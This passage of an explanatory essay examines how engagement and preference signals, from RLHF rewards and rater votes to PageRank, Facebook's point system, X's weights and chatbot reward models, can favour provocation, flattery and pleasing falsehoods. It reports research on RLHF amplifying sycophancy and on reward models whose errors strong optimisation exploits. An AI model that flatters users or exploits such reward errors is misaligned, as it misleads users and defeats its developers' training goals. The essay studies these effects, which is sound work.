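Raters can also change the outcome by lying. If the 55 who like the divisive answer pretend to prefer the vague answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's average drops to 45% and the vague answer's rises to 50%, so the divisive answer wins with its unchanged 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to lie like this under a Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the wishes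 of one rater chosen at random.

If everyone votes honestly and the vague answer remains an option, the divisive answer needs the support of more than two thirds of raters to come first. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a Borda count generally favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones with strong support and strong opposition. They also mention the standard complaint that it favours bland answers.

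### Strength of feeling

A vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a minor irritation, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

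An unsigned count errs in the opposite direction by giving too much weight to people with strong feelings, who are often the ones who react. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If each rater judges only one pair, the developer can't tell afterwards how strongly raters felt. An even split between two answers could mean that nobody cares, or that half the raters love one answer and hate the other. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases, under fairly mild assumptions. The time a rater takes to decide may also give some indication.

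Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit users could lose because of this missing information. They assume that each user gets a private benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Standard training fits one reward to all users, and so serves what they call a "mythical" user. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit users get. A distortion of 5 means that users could get a fifth of the average benefit that was possible.

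The result depends on β, a number that is high when people's votes follow their preferences closely. When β is large and each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, and this can grow exponentially with β when the developer keeps the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they are weak evidence of how a typical chatbot performs.

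Nash learning, the method with the best guarantee, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. If one answer beats each of the others, Nash learning without the drift constraint always gives that answer, so in the zoo example it would give the divisive one. Its better guarantee therefore doesn't come from avoiding controversy. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach the related conclusion that a single model serves differing people best if it aims at their average reward, but that finding this average takes extra information about the raters.

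### What optimisation adds

So far, each score has ranked a handful of existing items. Training a model, or sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, searches far more candidates and also finds the rare ones whose high score is a mistake.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for the usual form of RLHF, in which a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If training works perfectly, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × reward), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a larger multiplier, on average, than the answers that don't. When k is small, this depends on the two groups' average rewards, but when k is large, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest.

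The same reward can make provocation rarer under gentle training and much more common under stronger training. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are sound and score 40 on an unsigned count. The other 10% try to provoke. Nearly all of those score 10, but one in every thousand of the model's answers is a provocation that scores 115. Provocative answers average only 11, so gentle training reduces their share, from 10% to 7.7% at k = 0.01 and to 6.7% at k = 0.05. At k = 0.1 their share is 67%, and almost all of them are the kind that scores 115. A developer who had tried only the two gentler settings would have concluded that the reward discourages provocation.

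Sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar effect. With 100 samples, there is about a 10% chance that the rare provocative answer is among them, in which case it is kept. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 63%.

How badly selecting by a score goes wrong depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the true goal plus an error, and give citation counts as an example of a measure that stands in for being a good scientist. They find that if the errors follow a bell curve, the measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers, but more weakly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are more common than that, the measure can stop tracking the goal, so that stricter selection achieves nothing, or even move against it, so that stricter selection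 makes things worse.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the intuition that, when huge values are fairly common, a large sum of two quantities usually comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. An item with a very high score is then more likely to have an extreme error than to be both good and somewhat lucky. Where exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the same reasoning implies that a very high score usually reflects quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the benign case, in which optimisation stays useful.

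El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough guide for measures whose errors have a thick tail. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the limit for safe selection is about the top half of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of anything human come close to that, and picking one answer out of a thousand means selecting the top 0.1%.

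Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the item's quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when both the goal and the error rarely take extreme values. They also give an example in which the error often takes extreme values and optimising too far does harm. The independence assumption looks doubtful for an unsigned count, because an outrageous falsehood may well draw more hostile reactions than a minor slip. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worst case in which the worst items have the largest errors and raising the measure lowers quality without limit.

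An unsigned count has no ceiling, so hostile reactions can pile up on a single item, as they did on Wakefield's paper. An average win rate can't go above 100%, and a rater who hates an answer can only vote against it. This probably makes pairwise voting much less vulnerable to provocation under heavy optimisation. But during training, the reward is a model's prediction of how people would vote, and that prediction can be far too high for an unusual answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if extreme errors are common enough, the trained model can earn a very high reward without becoming more useful, despite the penalty for drifting from its starting point. A more accurate reward model would reduce these errors, but it would still give the pleasing falsehood a high score because raters do prefer it.

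## Search results and feeds ranked by links, replies and shares

Search engines rank pages partly by links, and social media feeds rank posts partly by replies, shares and clicks. Both have given some people a reason to provoke others, or at least to think that they would benefit from doing so.

### How PageRank counts a link

Google's founders openly borrowed from the study of scholarly citations. Brin and Page call the web's links a "citation (link) graph" in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, and note that others had already applied citation methods to the web by counting the links to a page. PageRank also gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. According to Bensman (2013), in *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank*, Narin had earlier devised a method that gave more weight to citations from heavily cited journals, and Garfield had achieved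 something similar by limiting the Science Citation Index to a core of such journals.

The published formula for the rank of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)).

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page's rank depends on the ranks of other pages, so the computer starts with a guess for every page and recalculates until the ranks barely change.

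Brin and Page justify the formula by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time. A page's rank is proportional to how often the surfer lands on it.

Suppose a newspaper page has a rank of 4 and contains 20 links. It adds 0.85 × 4/20 = 0.17 to the rank of each page it links to, whether the article praises that page or calls it a swindle. The formula has no negative terms, so a link can't lower the rank of the page it points to. Dividing by C(T), the number of links on the linking page, can favour critics. A page that denounces one shop and links only to it adds 85% of its own rank to the shop's, while a page that recommends 50 shops adds only 1.7% of its rank to each.

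Google also used the words in a link to work out what the target page was about, which let a page rank for words it didn't contain. Pranksters exploited this with "Google bombs", in which many people link to the same page with the same phrase. Jones describes the most famous one, in which searches for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography on the White House website. The hostile links raised that page's rank, but only in searches for that phrase.

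### The shop that welcomed complaints

In November 2010, David Segal of The New York Times reported on DecorMyEyes, an online shop that sold designer glasses. When one customer tried to return glasses she said were counterfeit, the owner, Vitaly Borker, harassed her by phone and email under a false name for about two months. Segal told WNYC Studios that he had found a message on a complaints website in which Borker said the complaints helped the shop's Google ranking. TechCentral.ie's *Google search update punishes bad businesses* reports that Borker told Segal negative comments helped "my return on investment".

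If Borker was right, the shop gained from its critics exactly as Tenner's debunked paper does. Jones makes the same comparison and adds that human readers would never mistake a paper for an authority if it was cited to be debunked.

Google disputed Borker's explanation within days. In *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), the Google engineer Amit Singhal wrote that links from complaint sites weren't really why the shop ranked well. Many of those sites marked their links "nofollow", a tag for links that search engines should give no weight. Some of the shop's most reputable links came from news organisations, including The New York Times itself. Bloomberg had linked to the shop, in neutral language, in an article about a lawsuit against the company.

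Google had an obvious interest in denying that its ranking rewarded abuse, but an outside check supported Singhal's account. Search Engine Land's *No, You Can’t Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews* traced the shop's links. Of the five complaint sites it examined, three mentioned the shop without linking to it, one used nofollow links, and only one had ordinary links. Many of the shop's more than 14,000 links came from automatically generated spam pages, and some looked paid for. The shop ranked well for one model of Versace sunglasses because a football blog at The New York Times had linked to the product page.

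Hostile links probably didn't raise Borker's shop in search results, although it is the best-known example of a business said to have risen that way. PageRank as published has the fault that Borker described, but most of the complaint sites avoided it by not linking to the shop or by using nofollow. Borker may also have gained in ways that link counts don't measure, for instance from people who read a complaint and visited the shop out of curiosity.

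Borker's customers suffered whether or not abuse raised his ranking, because he apparently believed that it paid, and a belief about a ranking can motivate people even if it is false. But few other merchants seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Segal called Borker an outlier and said that, in the complaints Segal handled, most companies were simply ignoring people. Borker later pleaded guilty to fraud and making threats, and went to prison.

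### Why Google did not subtract hostile links

Singhal described several remedies Google had considered. Blocking the one shop would not have solved the general problem. Showing customer reviews beside the search results would not have moved bad merchants down in the rankings. Sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, would have let Google turn critical comments into negative votes.

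Google already had a good sentiment analysis system but had not found a way to improve search much with it. The system would have missed the Bloomberg link because the article's wording was neutral. Singhal also objected, more generally, that demoting pages with negative comments about them could make it hard to find information about many elected officials and about important but controversial ideas.

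A person who searches for a senator's name wants the senator's page, however many people dislike the senator. A reader may also need to find a disputed scientific paper because others have attacked it. Counting hostile links isn't obviously a mistake in these searches, since the links are evidence that people consider the page worth knowing about. It becomes a problem when users take a high ranking as a recommendation, as someone choosing a shop might.

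Google's eventual fix was specific to shops. Singhal's team built an algorithm to detect and demote DecorMyEyes and hundreds of other merchants that, in Google's opinion, treated customers extremely badly. Singhal refused to explain how it worked, because merchants would try to get around it. Search Engine Land later added a note that Google had announced it would use merchants' aggregate reviews in its rankings. With reviews, Google can measure approval without working out whether each link is positive or negative. This suits shops well because a buyer usually knows whether the glasses arrived and whether they were fake, while readers of a news story or a medical study often have no comparable way of checking it.

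### Retracted papers and their retraction notices

A false article can also rank highly because the correction attracts little interest. In 2016 a Swedish group published a paper in *Science* claiming that fish eat plastic, with dire consequences for the ecosystem. The BBC covered it, and *Science* retracted the paper about a year later for fraud. Genot and Olsson (2021), in *The Dissemination of Scientific Fake News*, report that a search for "fish eat plastic" in mid-2018 still returned the BBC story on Google's first page, and that the first result to mention the retraction was on the second page.

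Genot and Olsson, of Lund University, examined 24 papers retracted for fabricated data between October and December 2018. In November 2019 they searched for each full title from a university computer and a computer at one author's home, using anonymous browsing to limit personalised results. They compared the positions of links to the article and links whose text began with "Retracted" or something similar.

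Google Search ranked the article above the retraction for 22 of the 24 papers on the university computer and 21 on the home computer. Google Scholar, which is designed for academic work, did no better, though Genot and Olsson had expected it to. For 21 papers, Scholar first showed a shortlist of best results, and 12 of those shortlists had no link to the retraction. Google Search left the retraction off its first page for two papers, and Scholar did so for five.

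To explain this, Genot and Olsson propose a "law of retraction": people generally find a retraction less interesting than the claim it withdraws, and so link to it less. They expect exceptions in polarised debates, where one side has a reason to publicise the retraction. The Wakefield paper fits this exception, because its critics had good reason to mention that The Lancet had withdrawn it.

The study did not count links, so it can't show that popularity caused the rankings. Genot and Olsson say Google used more than 300 signals besides PageRank. The practical harm is also uncertain, since many of the journals had put a notice on the article's own page, where a reader who clicked would see it. But if the proposed explanation is right, hostile links cause little of the problem, and counting every critical link as negative would not help a retraction notice that hardly anyone links to.

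### Facebook's point system

Links accumulate slowly, and most people never make one. A Facebook user can react to dozens of posts in a few minutes, which gives the company much more data and angry users many more chances to affect the ranking.

In January 2018 Facebook changed the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see first. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of the feed, announced that Facebook would prioritise posts that spark "conversations and meaningful interactions". The feed already used reactions, comments and shares. The new version predicted which posts users would want to interact with their friends about, and used a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI).

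Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes internal documents that give the following points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or word fragments. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they belonged to the same group, for example, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. (The Wall Street Journal's account of the documents gives some event replies 30 points, but agrees on the rest.)

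Facebook's scale gave a significant comment 30 times the weight of a like and six times the weight of an emoji, so a short insult could earn a post as many points as 30 likes. Both ratios exceed the fivefold ratio at which Donati and Song's posts would have scored higher in the areas that liked them less. The scale also favoured controversy in how it treated reshares. People who share an article without comment usually have no objection to it, while those who share it to denounce it will want to say so, and adding a comment could earn the post six times as many points as a silent share.

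Facebook chose these weights to get people to post more of their own material, not to promote arguments. Likes, comments and shares had fallen during 2017. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly measured how much feedback encourages someone to post again. A friend's comment on a holiday photo may well encourage as much posting as 30 likes. Facebook used the same weight for comments in an argument under a news story, and reduced it if the commenters were strangers but not if they were hostile.

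### What happened after the change

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral on its platform. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, quotes the email. Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If all those comments were significant and came from strangers, they would have been worth 144,000 points in Facebook's ranking. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience, and Peretti said that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

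BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, but a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern that November. In a memo described by Metz, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", the researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also checked 13 other publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A shocking story could attract both clicks and negative comments, so this alone doesn't show that the comments cause the clicks. Donati and Song's experiment, in which opposing comments raised link clicks, makes a causal explanation more plausible.

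Hagey and Horwitz also report that political parties told Facebook they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

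These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame Facebook. One security firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise came in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, when tempers would have been high however Facebook ranked posts. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before social media existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address whether Facebook gave parties a reason to exploit them.

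Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this factor for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The team then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then MSI was a target as well as a measure, so Facebook could reject a change that improved the feed because it lowered MSI.

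The scale did have benefits. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and that users found posts shared by close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. According to Facebook's documents, the gains from closeness were real but smaller than the harm from rewarding reshares and comments.

### The angry reaction

When ranking posts, Facebook at first counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. An employee asked early on whether this would produce a feed with more "controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of an investigation by The Washington Post. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

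Facebook first cut the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 announced internally that it would fall to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. User activity did not change, so although Facebook had feared losing engagement, it could apparently have made the change earlier with little loss.

People who leave an angry reaction may approve of the post. They may press it under a report of a cruel crime, for instance, because the crime is infuriating and the report is good. Other reactions are ambiguous too. Metz describes a 2019 note in which an employee explained that "haha" on a serious post comes across as an insult in Myanmar. To score reactions as positive or negative, a designer would have to decide what each emoji means in each country, and often on each kind of post.

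Setting the weight to zero avoids that decision and makes the emoji part of the score more like a count of approval alone. The change removed the most visible form of hostile engagement from the score, but an angry user could still add many points by typing a comment, which had a higher weight.

Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the angry emoji had left out the most important comparison, with "love". That reaction also counted for five likes, and people used it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. This is good evidence against the claim that anger was the main influence on Facebook's feed, but weaker evidence about which posts rise within a particular subject. News about a war or an election gets few hearts, so angry reactions may decide which political story comes first even if they are a small fraction of the total across Facebook.

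Facebook's usual penalty for content it considered harmful was to cut the post's score in half. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, according to documents that Nieman Lab describes, and could still appear at the top of a feed after the cut.

### X's weights

In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, the system predicted the probability of several actions, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Negative feedback, such as blocking the author or asking to see fewer such posts, had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had a weight of −369.

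The score was therefore partly signed, but a hostile user could raise or lower it depending on which button they pressed. A post with a 10% chance of drawing an angry reply and a 1% chance of drawing negative feedback would gain 1.35 from the first and lose 0.74 from the second, for a net score of 0.61. That is more than it would get from a user who was certain to like it and do nothing else.

According to Twitter's notes, engineers originally chose the weights so that each action contributed a similar amount to the average score. Replies are rarer than likes, so each reply got a higher weight, 13.5 compared with 0.5. This doesn't mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as good as a like, but a post that provokes an unusual number of replies still benefits.

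In January 2026 X released code for a newer system, which uses a large neural network to predict users' actions. It still combines the predictions into a weighted sum, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The release omitted the numerical weights, so outsiders can't calculate how many replies it takes to outweigh a block.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Feeds also depend on what others post and how users behave, so published weights alone can't show what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 American Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One contained the first posts in the user's normal feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other contained the most recent posts from accounts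 the user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. The participants rated posts from both sets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

Among political posts, 62% of those in the engagement-ranked set expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the engagement-ranked political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Reading the engagement-ranked posts also worsened participants' opinion of the other side.

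The team then compared the ranking with what users said they wanted. Across all subjects, participants slightly preferred the posts from the engagement ranking, but for political posts they preferred the chronological ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking simply gives people the politics they want, unless they misreported their preferences in the survey and their clicks were a better guide.

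When the researchers ranked the posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side. It also seemed to contain more of what users already agreed with, since people rarely ask to see criticism of their own party, so it would also favour falsehoods that users found pleasing.

The comparison is limited because a chronological feed is only one possible baseline, and it favours accounts that post often. The participants were also volunteers, and the ranking has changed since the audit. The audit measured anger and hostility but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the engagement ranking favoured false posts.

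### Hostile to the post or hostile to its target

A feed can get angrier even when people aren't arguing with the posts they see. In an analysis published by The Washington Post, researchers examined nearly three million American tweets and Facebook posts from members of Congress and partisan news outlets. Posts about the opposing party were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own party, and were almost exclusively negative. Most people who share an attack on the other party probably enjoyed it, so a hostile post can draw mostly friendly reactions.

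An experiment on Facebook supports the other explanation. In the research, described by Tulane University (2024), more than 500,000 Americans saw political posts, including posts for and against Donald Trump, and engaged more with those that went against their own beliefs. Reactions from people who disagree also raise Tenner's debunked paper.

Both can happen on the same site, and a single attack on a politician can rise in the ranking through reactions from both the politician's enemies and defenders. Subtracting hostile reactions would reduce only the gains from defenders. An attack that a party's supporters share among themselves would keep its high score because they approve of it. This matters for any fix, since much of the anger that Milli and colleagues found may have been anger that its audience liked.

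Clicks can favour negativity even though they express no opinion. Social Media Today reports a study in which each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. The gain is small, but a publisher that tests several headlines for every article can get it hundreds of times a week.

### Whether authors learn to provoke

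Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, tested whether ordinary users respond to these rewards. They trained software to detect moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Some had posted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the others about United Airlines having a passenger dragged off a plane.

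Users whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was modest. For a user who normally got five likes and shares, getting ten for an outraged tweet was associated with about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Small effects can accumulate over years of posting, but the study did not follow users long enough to establish how much they do.

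Other things change from day to day, so the team also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose between posts with and without outrage, and received likes and shares according to a hidden rule. When the rule favoured outrage, they learned to choose it. They also took cues from other posts in their simulated network. Real users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because they already knew what their followers expected.

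The rewards Brady and colleagues studied were likes and shares, which come largely from people who agree with a post. Their studies are therefore good evidence that people learn to express anger their followers approve of, but much weaker evidence that people learn to anger their own readers.

Money gives authors a more direct reason to provoke replies. In July 2023 X began paying popular accounts a share of the revenue from advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. Advertisements can appear among angry replies just as well as friendly ones. In late 2024 X switched to payments based on engagement from its paying subscribers, which still counts whether or not they like what they read.

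Posts that exploit this are usually called "rage bait", which Oxford University Press chose as its word of the year for 2025. One creator told the BBC in 2024 that all her videos with millions of views got them because of hateful comments. Such accounts show that some people provoke deliberately and believe it works, but not how common this is or how many would have posted the same things without payment. People who profit from abuse can also be mistaken about why, as the DecorMyEyes case shows.

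The BuzzFeed and party accounts have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Professional teams watched their own statistics closely and described how they had responded. Facebook paid them nothing for comments at the time, but reaching more people was enough of a reward. A language model trained to write for an audience could go through the same trial and error much faster.

### Clickbait can pay for quality

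Engagement also rewards good work, and the two effects interact. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a contest in which each creator decides how much to invest in quality and in tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks make an item less pleasant to consume, and users leave if an item isn't worth their time.

A creator who uses more tricks must therefore add quality to keep the audience. In the model's equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, items with more tricks also have higher quality, and Immorlica and colleagues find the same correlation in Twitter data. For example, an investigative report might use an irritating headline to draw people in and rely on its reporting to keep them from leaving.

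In this model, if a platform makes tricks harder to use, for instance by detecting clickbait, the average quality of what users consume can fall, because creators no longer need as much quality to compensate for the tricks. Users may still be better off because they put up with fewer tricks. But ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random, and once creators have adapted, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

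That last result requires a platform that can observe quality, which real platforms can't do. "Quality" here means what users value, so a well-made false story could score highly. The model is most useful as a warning against judging a ranking by its effect on existing posts, because authors will write different posts once the ranking changes.

### Experiments that changed the feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users had a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign, while a control group kept the normal one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. If engagement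 ranking makes people angrier and more partisan, removing it should have made them less so.

The chronological feed did change what people saw. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil language, as critics of engagement ranking would expect. But on both platforms it contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's normal ranking used many signals besides engagement, including some designed to limit unreliable content, and a chronological feed uses none of them.

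In a companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), the same group removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users then saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their knowledge of the news declined, and again there was no detectable effect on polarisation. So the reshares that worried Facebook's data scientists also contained much ordinary information.

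These are large randomised experiments, and they count heavily against the claim that engagement ranking quickly changes what its readers believe. Three months is short compared with the years most participants had already spent on Facebook, and people hear about an election from many other places. (Experiments that rerank posts specifically to reduce hostility test a different change and have had somewhat different results.)

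These experiments are much less informative about authors. Each participant's feed changed, but nearly everyone else's stayed the same, so parties and publishers had no reason to change what they wrote. Participants with chronological feeds still read posts by people competing for engagement. Testing whether authors would become less provocative would require changing the feed for a whole country, or at least for most of an author's audience, and waiting for authors to notice.

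### Whether people engage with what they value

People usually defend engagement signals by arguing that users spend their time on what they care about. Commenting on a friend's wedding photo and sharing a fundraising appeal are both engagement, and a feed that ignored them would probably be worse. Users in Milli's audit slightly preferred Twitter's ranking overall, which supports this defence, as does the number of hearts on Facebook.

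In Facebook's own research, Wang and Zhuo (2015), *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, reported that users often found a post meaningful without wanting to like it, comment on it or share it. Facebook responded by counting how long people spent on a post compared with others in their feed. This measure captures interest from people who don't react, but it also counts time spent staring at a car crash or reading a long argument in disbelief.

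Fortune (2017) describes how Facebook came to think of each user as having two selves, a behavioural one that clicks, likes and shares, and an aspirational one that wants things it doesn't click on. Neither is obviously the real one, since people may tell a survey that they want serious news because it sounds better than celebrity gossip, and may click on a quarrel they would gladly have missed. An engagement signal works well enough where the two selves agree, as they seem to for friends' photos. They differ most clearly over politics, where an item's score can rise because it annoys people, many of whom say afterwards that they would rather not have seen it.

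## Language models trained on engagement

What developers count as engagement partly determines whether a language model rewarded for it learns to provoke. Researchers have tested some engagement scores that count all replies, whether favourable or hostile, and others that are much closer to measures of approval.

### Learning from Reddit's replies and votes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, wanted to stop chatbots from giving bland answers such as "Me too!" The team, at Microsoft Research, used comments from the discussion site Reddit, where people can reply to a comment and also vote it up or down. They built three measures:

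- Width is the number of direct replies to a comment.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain of replies below it.
- Updown is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.

Width and Depth are unsigned counts, while Updown is a signed score. Width and Depth correlated at 0.86 with each other, but only at about 0.35 and 0.33 with Updown. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a comment often just upvote it, which fits Donati and Song's finding that supporters respond by clicking and opponents by writing.

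Comments in popular threads get more feedback of every kind, so the team compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other. For each measure, they trained a model to give a higher score to the reply with more feedback, using the same formula as Bradley–Terry. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could lose one of these comparisons but never win one. This kept the model from learning to favour hostility from the most disliked comments, however many replies they drew, but a comment with 61 upvotes and 60 downvotes could still win on Width.

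On new pairs of replies, the Width model picked the one with more feedback 75% of the time, the Depth model 70% and the Updown model 68%. The models seem to have learned mainly that questions get replies. Among five sample responses to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the Width model preferred a request for a good review paper, the Depth model a question about how the technology works, and the Updown model the offer of a free textbook. Words such as "why", "how" and "anyone" were typical of comments that drew many replies. These are averages, though, and would not reveal a few provocative comments with exceptionally high scores.

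The team also asked people which of two machine-written responses they would prefer to send or receive. In the combination of scores that best fitted their choices, Updown had a weight of 1.0, Depth 0.48 and Width −0.50. Width and Depth overlap so much that their separate weights mean little, so the negative weight is not good evidence that people dislike responses that draw many replies. Each of the three measures, combined only with a score for how human a response sounded, predicted 75% or 76% of people's choices. Reply counts therefore predicted approval about as well as votes did, at least for short conversational remarks.

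Gao and colleagues used their scores to choose among candidate responses and suggested reinforcement learning as a later step. *Proto* (2021) describes a later chatbot that used only the part of their scoring that judged whether a response sounded human.

### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested on the app's users whether a reward model could make a chatbot more engaging. The chatbot generated four possible responses to each user message, and the reward model selected which one to send. Only the reward model was trained on users' reactions, so the experiment tested selection by a score rather than reinforcement learning.

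The team tried three signals as training labels:

- Continuation counts a response as engaging if the user sends at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version, one is enough.
- No retry counts a response as engaging unless the user presses a button to get a different one.
- Star rating counts a response as engaging if the user gives it enough stars out of four. The app asks for ratings on 5% of responses.

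Measuring engagement by whether the user continues the conversation counts approving and disapproving replies the same way. If a user types "that's disgusting", the response that disgusted them gets a positive label. The retry button is closer to an approval signal, although it records only dissatisfaction.

Irvine and colleagues also measured retention, the share of new users who were still using the chatbot a given number of days after their first conversation. They used it to judge the results and did not train on it. In a thirty-day trial, they compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

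| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. This may be because some of the extra messages were complaints or corrections, which lengthen a conversation without making users want to return. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what users wrote, so this is a guess. Similarly, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, came back for fewer sessions if they had the longest ones, though this is only a correlation.

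The star ratings were less useful. Reward models that predicted whether a response would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% or 10%, while one that predicted whether it would get the full four had no clear effect. Since 84% of rated responses had four stars, avoiding bad responses apparently mattered more than finding the best ones.

The experiment shows that a company can increase engagement by selecting for it. The team assumed that people who keep talking find the chatbot captivating. They did not measure flattery, hostility or accuracy, so it is unclear what the selected responses were like.

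### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

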